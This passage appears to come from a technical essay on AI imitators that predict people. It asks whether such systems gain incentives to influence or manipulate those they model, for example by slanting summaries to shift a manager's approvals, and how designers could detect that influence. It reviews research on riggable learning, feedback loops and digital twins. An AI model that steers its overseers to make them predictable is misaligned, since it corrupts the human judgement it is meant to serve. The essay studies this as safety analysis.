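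They then answer several objections, including one from Eliezer Yudkowsky that bears on influence generally. A very good predictor may need a subroutine that decides what to think about next. The subroutine's goal is accurate prediction, and it might find that it can predict people best by controlling them. Cohen and Hutter reply by asking what such a subroutine would believe about its own choices:

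1. To pursue a goal, the subroutine needs a model of what its choices do.
2. During training, its choices have visibly affected only the computation that produces the prediction. Engineers build computers so that a running program doesn't disturb the outside world by accident.
3. A simple model, which they call Model N, covers only those effects. It can contain detailed knowledge of people, but it treats them as something to predict and not as something the subroutine's choices can alter.
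4. A more complicated Model M also describes how the choices affect the world outside the computer. Knowing a lot about the world doesn't supply this description, because the model must say what would happen under choices that the subroutine never makes.
5. Both models fit the subroutine's experience. Since Model N is simpler, the subroutine will rely on it and see no opportunity to influence anyone.

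The argument is persuasive for an imitator trained on a fixed log but weaker for one that learns in use. If bad answers on borderline claims lead the manager to stop sending such claims, later training data will reflect the effect of the imitator's choices on the outside world, and a model that includes this effect will fit the data better than Model N. Another part of the argument still applies. Cohen and Hutter point out that later events are irrelevant to a subroutine whose only goal is to get the current prediction right. In reply to a separate objection, they add that a subroutine need not treat its environment as lasting beyond the next training update. Steering helps only on later requests, so a subroutine with such a short horizon has no reason to try it.

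In a 2019 post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger argues that the simplest way to reproduce human decisions may be to reproduce the planning behind them, and that training is unlikely to get the planning exactly right. For instance, a person might plan over a limited period, while the learned version has no such limit. Suppose the manager judges claims by their effect on this quarter's budget, and the imitator learns to judge them by their effect on all future budgets. The imitator might then try to change the manager's attitudes for the sake of those budgets. Freezing the target wouldn't remove this reason to influence the manager, because it comes from the learned plan and not from the score.

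Cohen and Hutter restate the objection as the claim that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". They reply that a predictor has to explain all its data, and the theory that people act like people in most contexts but plan optimally in a few is more complicated than the theory that they always act like people. Even very thorough human work looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee a result. If a small correction would make the learned program fit the data better, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make it.

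This reply works well against the restated objection but is less conclusive against Krueger's own example, in which the learned planner is only slightly wrong. Training can correct the missing time limit only if the record contains decisions that the limit affected, and a log of routine claims may contain few. Krueger was uncertain how much the problem matters, noting that such errors may be relatively harmless and that designers could restrict the imitator to models that don't plan.

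Few of today's language models are pure imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents that developers keep close to a purely predictive base policy. The argument about Model N applies to the base policy but not to the behaviour that reinforcement learning adds.

### What happens when predictors affect their subjects

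Oesterheld and colleagues show theoretically that when a forecast can change its target, the best-scoring forecast may not be honest. They model a person's reaction as a function f, where f(p) is the true probability of each outcome after the predictor announces p. A forecast p is honest if f(p) = p. For any strictly proper score, there are reactions for which the only honest forecast is not the best-scoring one, even when outcomes respond only weakly to forecasts. If f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, a best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability.

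How dishonest it is depends on the strength of the reaction. For the quadratic score, another strictly proper score, they prove that

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ K ‖p − u‖

where p is the best-scoring forecast, u gives every outcome the same probability, the bars measure distance, and K is the most that f(p) can move per unit of movement in p. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.100. A frozen target corresponds to K = 0, so the error disappears. This supports freezing as far as the answer to any given request is concerned, though the bound doesn't deal with which requests arrive.

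Redesigning the score is a poor substitute. With two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the error as small as they like, but only with scores whose stakes vary enormously between probabilities. An imitator that writes replies chooses among far more than two outcomes, and with three or more, no proper score achieves this for every f of a given strength.

They also consider training methods that, like present-model scoring, hold the outcome probabilities fixed while improving the forecast, then update the probabilities and repeat. Under suitable conditions, these methods settle on an honest forecast without selecting it for being predictable. Their bank-run example shows that the forecasts can still influence the outcome. Suppose the newspaper repeatedly replaces its forecast with the probability of a run that the last forecast produced. Its forecasts fall towards 10% if it starts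 at 55%, and rise towards 90% if it starts at 65%. Those two have the best expected scores of the three honest forecasts, and the newspaper approaches one of them with no incentive to do so.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether short-sighted training keeps learners from exploiting their influence. Besides the prediction test in which population-based training brought out the incentive to do so, they built a test from the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In their version, a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step, but cooperating earns a full point more at the next. A learner trained only on its current reward should defect.

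Ordinary gradient training produced defectors, and population-based training often produced cooperators. Q-learning, a common method, sometimes produced cooperators without a population. In three of five runs, learners that gave no weight to future reward kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. A learner that tends to repeat its moves usually cooperates just after having cooperated, when rewards are higher, and it attributes the higher reward to its current move. It doesn't need to plan ahead or represent its influence on the next step. Cohen and Hutter's argument about what a subroutine believes therefore doesn't rule out this kind of failure, although the learners in these tests were far simpler than any useful imitator.

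In the simulated recommender, Krueger and colleagues let users' interests change and let dissatisfied users leave. A frozen target would remove the changes in interests from the score, but not the departures, which change who sends the next request. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually had only one type of user. Population-based training sped up this change, but it increased the shifts only among learners with an accuracy above about 60%, which suggests that a system must predict fairly well before it can exploit its influence.

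The paper also tests a countermeasure called context swapping, which rotates learners among several copies of the environment so that one learner's influence mostly benefits the next. It sharply reduced the unwanted behaviour in the two small tests but didn't work well in the recommender.

An imitator scored against a frozen target could benefit from the same kind of selection. Suppose developers try out two versions and keep the one with the lower average loss in use. The accurate version receives the usual mix of requests, half of them borderline, and has a loss of 0.436. The other version forecasts 40% on borderline requests but has driven most of them away, so its loss is only 0.254. The developers would choose the worse imitator, even though neither version planned anything. If they instead tested both on the same fixed set of requests, half of them borderline, the accurate version would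 have the lower loss, 0.436 compared with 0.476.

A fixed test set gradually goes out of date, though. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds, using 192 experimental settings, that the requests people send to language models change considerably after deployment, and that this affects the performance of models trained on earlier requests. Such changes also make steering hard to recognise. If borderline claims become rare, the imitator may have discouraged them, or the company may have clarified its policy.

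There is little evidence from language models that imitate people they can influence. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) comes close to this set-up. An assistant drafts a reply, predicts how the user will respond to it, and may revise the draft before showing it. The training program compares each prediction with the user's actual response to the draft they saw, or with a simulated user's response to a discarded one. It treats the draft as fixed and trains the assistant to assign that response a higher probability, so this part of the training rewards better prediction but doesn't reward choosing drafts with predictable responses. If developers also rewarded the assistant for its total accuracy over a conversation, it would have a reason to choose such drafts.

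*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning experiments that rewarded language models for pleasing simulated users, some of whom were "gameable", rather than for imitating them. When users wanted encouragement for what they were doing, hedging or deflecting lowered the reward and asking questions raised it. In another environment, the reward depended mostly on how well a response agreed with the user's beliefs. The experiments show what a language model can gain by adapting to a susceptible user, but they don't measure whether an imitator would make such a user more predictable.

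## What can no longer be checked once the person has changed

A frozen snapshot predicts how someone would have responded at training time. Years later the person may have changed, and nobody can ask their earlier self a new question. Designers can then test largely just the predictions for which they saved the person's answers.

### Four kinds of question

Answers on record are the easiest to check. If the log shows that the manager refused a minibar claim in March, anyone can test whether the snapshot predicts a refusal. However, a correct prediction is weak evidence that the snapshot imitates the manager well, because a model fitted to that log may have memorised the decision.

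A harder test uses sealed answers, which designers collect from the manager at training time, keep out of the training data and open later. The manager gave these answers before the imitator had done anything, so they remain evidence of what the manager was like then, whatever has happened since. If the true match rate is 80%, the rate measured on 400 sealed answers will typically be off by about 2 percentage points.

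Sealed answers become a less reliable test each time they are reused. Developers who try ten versions of an imitator on the same answers and keep the top scorer are partly selecting for luck. They could open the answers in four batches of 100 instead, but the score from each batch would typically be off by about 4 points.

A model's training data can also contain the answers it is tested on. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found that language-model simulations of real people showed a strong default effect, a tendency to accept a preselected option, in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one. They suspect that the model had learned about the classic result from its training data.

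Most requests that arrive after training are new questions of a familiar kind. The past manager never saw this week's hotel claim, but designers may have set aside the manager's decisions on a random sample of hotel claims from that time. If this week's claim resembles those, the match rate on the sample is a fair estimate of how often the snapshot is right about such claims, though it doesn't show whether the snapshot is right about this one.

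Other questions could not have been asked at training time. Suppose a law passed two years after training entitles employees to claim part of their home heating costs. Nobody could have shown the manager such a claim, because the law didn't exist. The kennel claim is a borderline case, because someone could have asked the manager about kennels at training time, but nobody did, and it is now too late.

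### An answer that nobody can observe

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, explains why this last kind of question is out of reach. He considers a unit u, such as a person, who could receive either a treatment, t, or a control, c. Y_t(u) is how the person would respond to the treatment and Y_c(u) is how they would respond to the control. The effect of the treatment on that person is

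Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

Nobody can observe how the same person responds both to the treatment they received and to the one they didn't. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who lives another four years after standard treatment. Her doctors will never know that she would have died after one year if she had received a new operation instead.

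For a snapshot, let u be the manager at training time and the treatment be hearing the question about heating costs. The manager did not hear it, so the answer they would have given was never recorded, and nothing they do later counts as an observation of it. Better models can improve the estimate, and QACI defines answers of this kind mathematically, but neither provides an observation to check the estimate against.

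Holland also requires that each unit could have received either treatment. It's debatable whether the heating question meets this condition. Designers can imagine someone describing the future law to the manager, but the manager's answer might depend on the description. The manager might refuse after reading only the legal text but approve after learning why legislators passed the law. Designers must put one description into the situation x, and no fact about the past determines which one is right.

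The fundamental problem also affects claims about influence. If the manager's approval rate has risen from 60% to 80%, the imitator's share of the rise depends on what the rate would be today without the imitator. Holland says that scientists and ordinary people routinely get round this by assuming that things stay the same. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the switch turned it on, because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark.

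Designers could try the same with the manager, withholding the imitator for one month and supplying it the next. According to Holland, this comparison needs two assumptions. Temporal stability means the response to the control doesn't depend on when someone measures it. Causal transience means going through the control first doesn't alter the later response to the treatment. A month without the imitator probably wouldn't affect the manager much, but people change from month to month anyway, so temporal stability is doubtful. Reversing the order would be worse, because the imitator's influence would have to wear off before the second month began.

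### When the living person confirms a mistake

Suppose the snapshot correctly shows that the manager approves 60% of borderline requests, but the imitator forecasts 80%. The manager reads the imitator's drafts every day, and the manager's own approval rate gradually rises to 80%. Developers then test the imitator by asking the manager to judge a new batch of borderline requests. The manager approves 80% of them, so the imitator appears to match perfectly.

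The table compares this imitator with one that forecasts 60%. It gives the average loss in nats.

| Forecast | Against sealed answers | Against the manager after the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.592 |
| 80% | 0.778 | 0.500 |

Developers who relied on the living manager would prefer the imitator that was wrong about the manager at training time. Even a few sealed answers would probably prevent this, because an approval rate estimated from 50 answers is typically off by about 7 percentage points, while the imitator's is off by 20.

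Cosley, Lam and colleagues found in *Is seeing believing?* (2003) that users of a film recommender tended to rate towards the prediction on the screen, whether or not it was accurate. According to a University of Michigan lecture on the study, people who rated a film again gave the same rating 60% of the time, and more often when they saw an accurate prediction. Showing people a prediction can therefore make them look more consistent and the system look more accurate. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues warn in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that such distorted ratings give the system inaccurate information about what its users like.

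Developers can reduce the problem by asking for the manager's decision before showing the draft. The draft on the screen then can't influence that decision, but a manager whose standards have shifted over several months will still approve 80%. Cosley and colleagues also found that users can detect a system that manipulates its predictions. This offers some protection, but a manager may find it harder to notice a small bias spread over hundreds of expense claims.

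### Separating natural change from influence

A group of people who never use the imitator can show how much would have changed without it. Suppose designers freeze models of 1,000 managers and compare each model's predictions with its manager's decisions on similar requests. The models match 80% of held-out answers at training time. A year later they match 76% of the answers from managers who never used the imitator and 70% of the answers from managers who did. The total mismatch among managers who used it divides into three parts:

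100 − 70 = (100 − 80) + (80 − 76) + (76 − 70) = 20 + 4 + 6

The models already failed to match 20% of answers at training time. Natural change added 4 percentage points, and exposure to the imitator added 6.

The last figure is trustworthy only if designers assigned the imitator at random. If managers had chosen for themselves, those whose jobs were changing fastest might have been the keenest to use it, and the 6 points would include the effects of their changing jobs. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. The difference between them then estimates what Holland calls the average causal effect:

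T = E(Y_t) − E(Y_c)

where E is the average over everyone in the study.

The precision of the estimate still depends on group size. With 500 managers in each group and one answer from each, the 6-point difference would typically be off by about 3 points. With 100 in each group, it would be off by about 6, so designers could not tell the effect from chance. The groups must also stay separate. If managers without the imitator learn new habits from colleagues who have it, their match rate falls too, and the comparison understates the imitator's influence.

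A 6-point fall also doesn't mean that the imitator changed 6% of answers. It might have changed 14%, moving 10% away from the models' predictions and 4% towards them. If every change went towards the predictions, exposure would raise the match rate, as it did for the imitator that forecast 80%. Designers therefore need to compare the two groups' answers with each other as well as with the models' predictions.

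The average also doesn't show what happened to any one manager. Every manager who used the imitator might have become 6 points harder to match, or a tenth of them might have become 60 points harder while the rest stayed the same. The answers each of these managers would have given without the imitator are missing.

Designers can estimate the immediate effect of drafts on one manager by randomising requests instead of people. Suppose they show the manager a draft for a random half of borderline requests, and the manager approves 84% with a draft and 80% without. The drafts' average immediate effect is then 4 percentage points. But if months of drafts had already raised the manager's approval rate from 60% to 80%, that rise would affect both halves equally, and the experiment would not detect it.

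When a kind of question first comes up after training, there is no record of how well the frozen models would have matched people's answers to it at training time. Suppose the models match 58% of decisions on heating claims from managers who never used the imitator, and 52% from managers who did. Because the managers were randomly assigned, the 6-point difference still measures the effect of exposure. But the 42 points of mismatch in the unexposed group combine natural change with errors the models would have made from the start. Natural change accounts for 2 of those points if the models would have matched 60% of answers at training time, or 17 if they would have matched 75%, and the later answers are equally consistent with both.

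Designers might reuse the 4 points of natural change they measured on familiar requests, but people change at different speeds on different subjects. For *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,034 US adults three times between September and November 2026. Over those eight weeks, which included the midterm elections and a fall in the stock market, the confidence of Democrats and Republicans moved apart by 11.2 points. Stockholders' confidence fell by 5.2 points relative to that of people without stocks. A rate of change measured on other questions or in a quieter period could easily be wrong for heating claims.

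### How often people repeat their own answers

Even someone who hasn't changed may answer the same question differently on another day, so part of the original 20-point mismatch may be nobody's error. Suppose the managers repeat 85% of their yes-or-no decisions when designers ask again after two weeks. If they depart from their usual answer with the same probability, e, on every request, then

2e(1 − e) = 0.15

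which makes e about 8%. Even a model that always knew a manager's usual answer would match only 92% of decisions. About 8 of the 20 points would then come from the managers' inconsistency and 12 from the models.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study to adjust for this. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants then completed surveys and experiments, and repeated them about two weeks later. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript and told it to imitate that person.

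On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations matched the participant's answer 68.85% of the time. Participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the simulation's accuracy by the participant's consistency, and this normalised accuracy averaged 0.85.

This figure doesn't measure how well the simulations would predict participants' answers two weeks later. The researchers scored the simulations against the original answers, which participants gave in the same wave as the interview, and used the later answers only to measure consistency.

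An imitator can match a person's decisions more often than the person repeats them, so retest consistency isn't an upper limit on accuracy. If a manager approves a random 60% of borderline requests, they will repeat their decision on a given request only 52% of the time. An imitator that also approves a random 60% matches 52% of the manager's decisions, so its normalised accuracy (accuracy divided by retest consistency) is 1. One that approves everything matches 60% and has a normalised accuracy of 1.15, although the manager refuses 40% of these requests. The logarithmic score doesn't have this flaw, because an imitator that is certain of approval incurs an infinite loss the first time the manager refuses.

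A longer interval before the retest also allows for more real change, which lowers consistency and so makes any given accuracy look better. Park and colleagues compared 131 of their questions with results from earlier General Social Survey panels, whose waves were two years apart. Their participants' two-week consistency was higher than the panels' reliability on 108 of those questions, which they take as a sign that their benchmark was not too lenient.

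They also had to decide which answers were already in the interviews. They screened all 54,694 pairings of a survey question with an interview question and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions. Because a transcript can reveal the answer to a question that wasn't asked, the interviews still contained explicit answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

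### Digital twins and the people they represent

Researchers call a simulation of one real person a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the twin's task as answering new questions the way that person would, and acknowledges that no set of inputs fully captures anyone. Twins can be cheap to build from survey answers, so researchers have now scored thousands of them against the people they represent.

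Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published *Twin-2K-500*, the dataset behind much of this work. The participants, 2,058 US adults, answered 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, money and other subjects over three waves in early 2025. The researchers held back the answers to 88 questions, from classic experiments on biased reasoning and a pricing study, and built the twins from the rest. In a fourth wave, about four weeks after the first, they repeated the 88 questions to measure how consistently people answered.

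The study scores yes-or-no answers as right or wrong and gives partial credit for close answers to numerical questions. The twins scored 71.72%, compared with 81.72% for participants repeating their own answers, so the twins' normalised accuracy was about 88%. But random guessing scored 59.17%, which is 72% of the participants' score. The twins' improvement over guessing was 56% of the participants' improvement over guessing.

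Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, run between April and June 2025. The studies had 1,784 participants and compared 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article. The table shows how much the twins gained from personal information.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
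| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (language model alone) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same. It can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people rate their feelings as 2 and 4 on a scale of 1 to 7. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are off by one point each, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair is in the right order. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

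*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) finds even less individual information in the Twin-2K-500 data. After statistical adjustment, twins tracked differences between people with a median correlation of 0.028 across 12 experimental comparisons, and only two correlations were above 0.10 in size. In a framing experiment, which tests whether wording a choice in terms of gains or losses affects it, the average effect was 0.761 standard deviations among people and 0.941 among their twins, but the correlation between people and their own twins was 0.003. Twins can therefore come fairly close to an experiment's average effect while providing almost no information about which people responded to it.

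*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that when models predicted people's personality test scores from their writing, the predictions were often close to what the models would have predicted for anyone, though GPT-4 did better in a few cases.

A match rate of 80% on sealed answers may reflect what almost any manager would have decided. Designers can test this by scoring each manager's model against a different manager's answers. If the swapped models match 77% of the answers, only 3 points of the match rate depend on pairing each model with the right manager.

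Park and colleagues reported more encouraging results in a 2026 revision of their study. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 each person's interview and survey answers, leaving out the questions it had to predict. In a test with 200 participants, these simulations matched the person they modeled on 73% of survey answers and a generic simulation on 64%. Simulations given only demographic information were closer to the generic simulation, matching it on 75% of answers and the person on 61%. A simulation can evidently reflect the individual when the material about them is rich and the questions resemble that material.

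In the five economic games, where participants decided how to share or invest real money, no simulation that worked from a written description of the person came closer to their choices than predicting the average choice for everyone. Good results on sealed questions about attitudes would therefore be weak evidence that a simulation can predict how a person handles money, even though both kinds of question existed at training time.

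Peng and colleagues made their data public so that others could test new methods on it. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) describes a rerun of the 19 studies with new twins. Reuse like this makes results easy to compare, but public answers may enter the training data of later models and make those models look better at predicting the participants than they are.

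### How long after the interview anyone has tested

Most of these studies have a short interval between the information that researchers gave the model and the answers they scored it against.

| Study | When people gave the scored answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues (2024 version) | Same wave as the interview | 69% correct, against 81% for people repeating themselves |
| Toubia and colleagues | Same three waves as the other answers | 72% accuracy, against 59% for guessing |
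| Lin and colleagues | Eight weeks after the first survey | Correlation of 0.089 with individual change |
| Peng and colleagues | One to five months after the survey waves | 75% accuracy, against 73% without personal information |
| Jia and colleagues | Up to a year after the cutoff | 53% correct, against 48% without personal information |

Lin and colleagues come closest to isolating natural change, because they scored the change itself. On each of five questions about the economy, between 68% and 85% of participants gave the same answer four weeks later. The researchers simulated each participant from their first survey, then gave the simulations only public news. Across 14 comparisons between groups, such as stockholders and people without stocks, predicted and actual changes over eight weeks had a correlation of 0.93. For individuals, the correlation was 0.089 after adjusting for where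 each person started. This is very unlikely to be chance, since the correlation was higher than in 999 of 1,000 tests in which the researchers swapped predictions between similar people, but it is far too weak to show how any one person has changed.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) has the longest interval. It uses data from a Dutch panel that questions the same households repeatedly. The models received people's answers from before 2023 and predicted the same people's answers from 2023 and 2024. The result in the table comes from a task with 500 people whose scored answers were all from 2023, on subjects such as health, work and politics. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no information about the person, 50.7% with 34 background facts, and 53.1% with a profile and the most relevant earlier answers. The best model,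 Gemini 3 Flash, reached 53.6%.

Those figures combine model error with natural change in each person. That change covers up to a year since the cutoff, and often more, because the models drew on each person's full history of answers to one-off surveys. To separate error from change, the researchers would have needed a match rate on held-out answers from before 2023, which none of their six reliability measures provides.

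None of the five studies randomly assigned a group to read their own twins' answers during the interval, so none can estimate the effect of this exposure. Testing it would require an imitator in daily use, a group without it, and answers sealed before either group began.

A snapshot of someone in 2020 should answer as that person would have in 2020, even when it is used years later. A snapshot built on a general-purpose language model may instead bring in knowledge and attitudes from other years. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested twins on 16 survey waves from the COVID-19 period and found that telling the model the date and circumstances barely changed its predictions. The twins were weak on judgements that depended on the historical moment. Designers who build a snapshot on a general-purpose model would especially need sealed answers to questions that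 call for such judgements.

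## Whether later observations let influence back in

Some of the answers that keep a model up to date may come from a person whom the imitator has already changed. Suppose the learning program starts with 100 of the manager's decisions on borderline requests, 60 of them approvals. After months of slanted summaries, the manager approves 95 of the next 100. If the program pools all 200 decisions, its estimate of the approval rate becomes

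(60 + 95) / (100 + 100) = 0.775

and the lowest possible loss against that estimate falls from 0.673 nats to 0.533. Later answers gradually swamp the early ones. If the manager keeps approving 95% of requests, the estimate reaches 88% after 400 influenced decisions and 91.5% after 900.

The pooled estimate describes neither period well. A forecast of 77.5% has an expected log loss of 0.750 nats per request for the early manager and 0.317 for the influenced one, compared with 0.673 and 0.199 for the best forecasts. Designers could give recent answers more weight to help the model follow natural change, but influence would then enter the estimate faster too.

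### When the imitator gains and when the estimate only drifts

If designers score a planner by its future estimate, the planner still gains by slanting the summaries, though the early answers make the gain smaller. Once the estimate has reached 77.5%, the planner gains 0.140 nats per request, compared with 0.474 when scored against the live manager. If the planner again loses 5 nats in total by nudging, it makes up the loss by the 36th request afterwards instead of the 11th.

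A theorem by Carroll and colleagues suggests why dilution doesn't solve the problem. They consider a person with two possible reward functions who can move from the first to the second but not back, and a system scored by the person's current rewards. If the system's long-run average reward is higher after the change than the best it could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change, because the lasting gain eventually outweighs any one-time loss of reward.

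If designers score the planner by its present estimate of 60%, slanted summaries don't raise its score, but the estimate can still drift between months. Suppose the layout of the drafts happens to make the manager approve 5 percentage points more often than the model predicts, and the manager decides 100 requests a month. If the program refits the model to only the latest month's answers, the estimate will rise from 60% to 95% in seven months. If it pools every answer since the start, the estimate will reach about 71% after a year. This happens even though no plan was designed to cause it and the scoring didn't reward it, because each month's planner is scored against an estimate that earlier drafts influenced.

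Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that excludes its own choices from its evidence. It is still open to the same drift because it counts the manager's later answers in full.

### How far people move towards what a system shows them

Experiments have found such shifts in both wording and opinions. For *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos had just over 100 people write picture captions with and without next-word suggestions. Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words that the system had not predicted. A program that learned from those captions would represent the writers as more predictable than they had been without suggestions.

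In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people without one, and their answers to a later survey shifted in the same direction. The shift in survey answers is the bigger problem for a learning program, because those answers would look like independent evidence of what these people thought. Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran two similar experiments with 2,582 people and found that warning them about the assistant's bias didn't prevent the shift.

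AI suggestions can also make different people's writing more alike. In a 2025 study by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 118 people from India and the United States wrote about culturally familiar subjects. The Indian participants moved towards Western writing styles when they received AI suggestions.

The closest study to the loop in the expenses example is Glickman and Sharot's *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements*, which reports experiments with 1,401 people. In one, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. The first group answered "more sad" about 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers exaggerated this bias and answered "more sad" about 65% of the time. A new group then worked alongside the network, and their rate rose from about 50% to 56%. The network was in effect an inaccurate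 imitator of the first group, and retraining it on the second group's answers would have trained it partly on its own mistake.

None of these systems gained anything by changing people, so the experiments measure effects, not incentives. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) shows such an incentive, though mainly with simulated people. In one task, a simulated person steers a robot arm to put an object in one of three trays without noticing that only one has room. The robot is rewarded for finishing the task and keeping its interventions small, not for changing the person's mind. A robot with a model of how the person learns still pushed hard at the start, until the person wanted the tray with room, because this saved effort later. A robot that treated the person's preferences as fixed eventually stopped intervening and carried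 out the person's commands.

Tian and colleagues also tested ten real people who were learning to steer a robot arm with hand gestures. Here the robot's reward did include improving the person's understanding, and people gave commands closer to the best possible ones when the robot taught them. The experiment shows that a planner can use a learned model of people to change them on purpose, though the sample was small and most people would welcome the change.

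### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that describe how far a learner can steer its own conclusions. They consider an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. Let R be the reward function it ends up with and π the policy it follows. The learning process is unriggable if

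E[R | π] is the same for every π

where E is the average over everything that might happen. Otherwise it is riggable. The stronger property is being uninfluenceable, which requires that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where h is the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and the sum runs over the possible environments, μ. The environment alone then settles how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the agent's actions can only help it find out which environment it is in.

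Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Even if asking the mother carried a penalty of 1, the child would ask her and receive 9, although the penalty makes that choice worse under both reward functions. If the four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because each parent is as likely to say "banker" as "doctor". But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines which answer counts.

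In a small gridworld based on this example, Armstrong and colleagues found that a riggable agent may avoid learning. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent stayed away from them, remained undecided and pursued the money. It calculated its reward as 4.9, but by the parents' standard the reward was −0.1.

The pooled estimate of the manager's approval rate is riggable. Its expected value stays at 60% if the imitator does nothing and rises to 77.5% if the imitator slants the summaries.

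Everitt and colleagues describe uninfluenceable learning by the weaker property, that the agent's actions don't change the expected conclusion. This isn't enough for an imitator. If it could unsettle the manager so that they were equally likely to end up approving 90% or 30% of borderline requests, the expected estimate would remain 60%, so this wouldn't count as rigging. But a planner scored by its later model would see its expected loss fall from 0.673 nats to 0.468, the same improvement it would get from discovering that the rate had been 90% or 30% all along.

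Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want uninfluenceable learning have to settle a great deal in advance. An imitator whose makers expect to correct its learning program later will probably not meet the definition of uninfluenceable.

### Inferring the past person from later answers

One way to make learning uninfluenceable is to treat the person at training time as a hidden quantity. Later answers then serve as evidence about that person and don't redefine the standard. Everitt and colleagues call this approach direct learning. For an imitator, with θ0 for the person's state of mind at training time and D for the later answers, Bayes' rule gives

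p(θ0 | D) ∝ p(θ0) p(D | θ0, h)

where h includes what the imitator showed the person. The last factor, the likelihood, states how probable the later answers would be if the person had started in state θ0 and then lived through that history. If it accounts correctly for the slanted summaries, 95 approvals out of 100 need not raise the estimate of the original rate at all.

Under Everitt and colleagues' Claim 4, an agent that learns a hidden reward function in this way can have only one instrumental goal for the user's data, which is to make the data more informative about that function. The claim requires assumptions analogous to those behind Claim 2, including privacy, which a living manager's decisions violate. Seeking more information also isn't always harmless, because an agent might interrogate someone forcefully to learn more about what they want.

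The likelihood is the main difficulty. The agent never observes the hidden standard, so it can't learn from data how that standard produces answers. Designers have to specify this relationship. They commonly assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with.

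The expenses example shows how much depends on the choice. Let p be the manager's approval rate at training time for some kind of claim, and let s be the share of would-be refusals that the influence turns into approvals. The later approval rate is then

p + s(1 − p)

This model gives the pooled estimate when designers assume that s is zero. For borderline requests, the early answers put p at 60%, so a later rate of 95% implies that s is 0.875. But nobody has early answers about the heating claims that a new law made possible. If the influenced manager approves 90% of those, the estimate of the original manager's rate depends entirely on the s that designers assume.

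| Assumed share of refusals turned into approvals | Inferred original approval rate for heating claims |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.875 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0% |

Every row predicts the same 90% approval rate today, so more heating decisions can't show which row is right. The s of 0.875 estimated from borderline requests may not apply to heating claims, because slanted summaries may work differently on different subjects. Even if it does, an estimate of s from 100 answers in each period is typically off by about 0.06, so the original approval rate for heating claims could be anywhere from zero to nearly 50%.

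Tian and colleagues worked on a related problem, fitting a neural network to predict how a person's beliefs change with experience. They assumed that people act almost optimally given their current beliefs. In simulations, where the researchers knew the hidden beliefs, better predictions of people's actions went along with better estimates of those beliefs. The simulations were a favourable test, because the simulated people followed the near-optimal rule that the method assumes. With real participants, the researchers had no record of the hidden beliefs to check the estimates against, so they measured the quality of people's commands instead.

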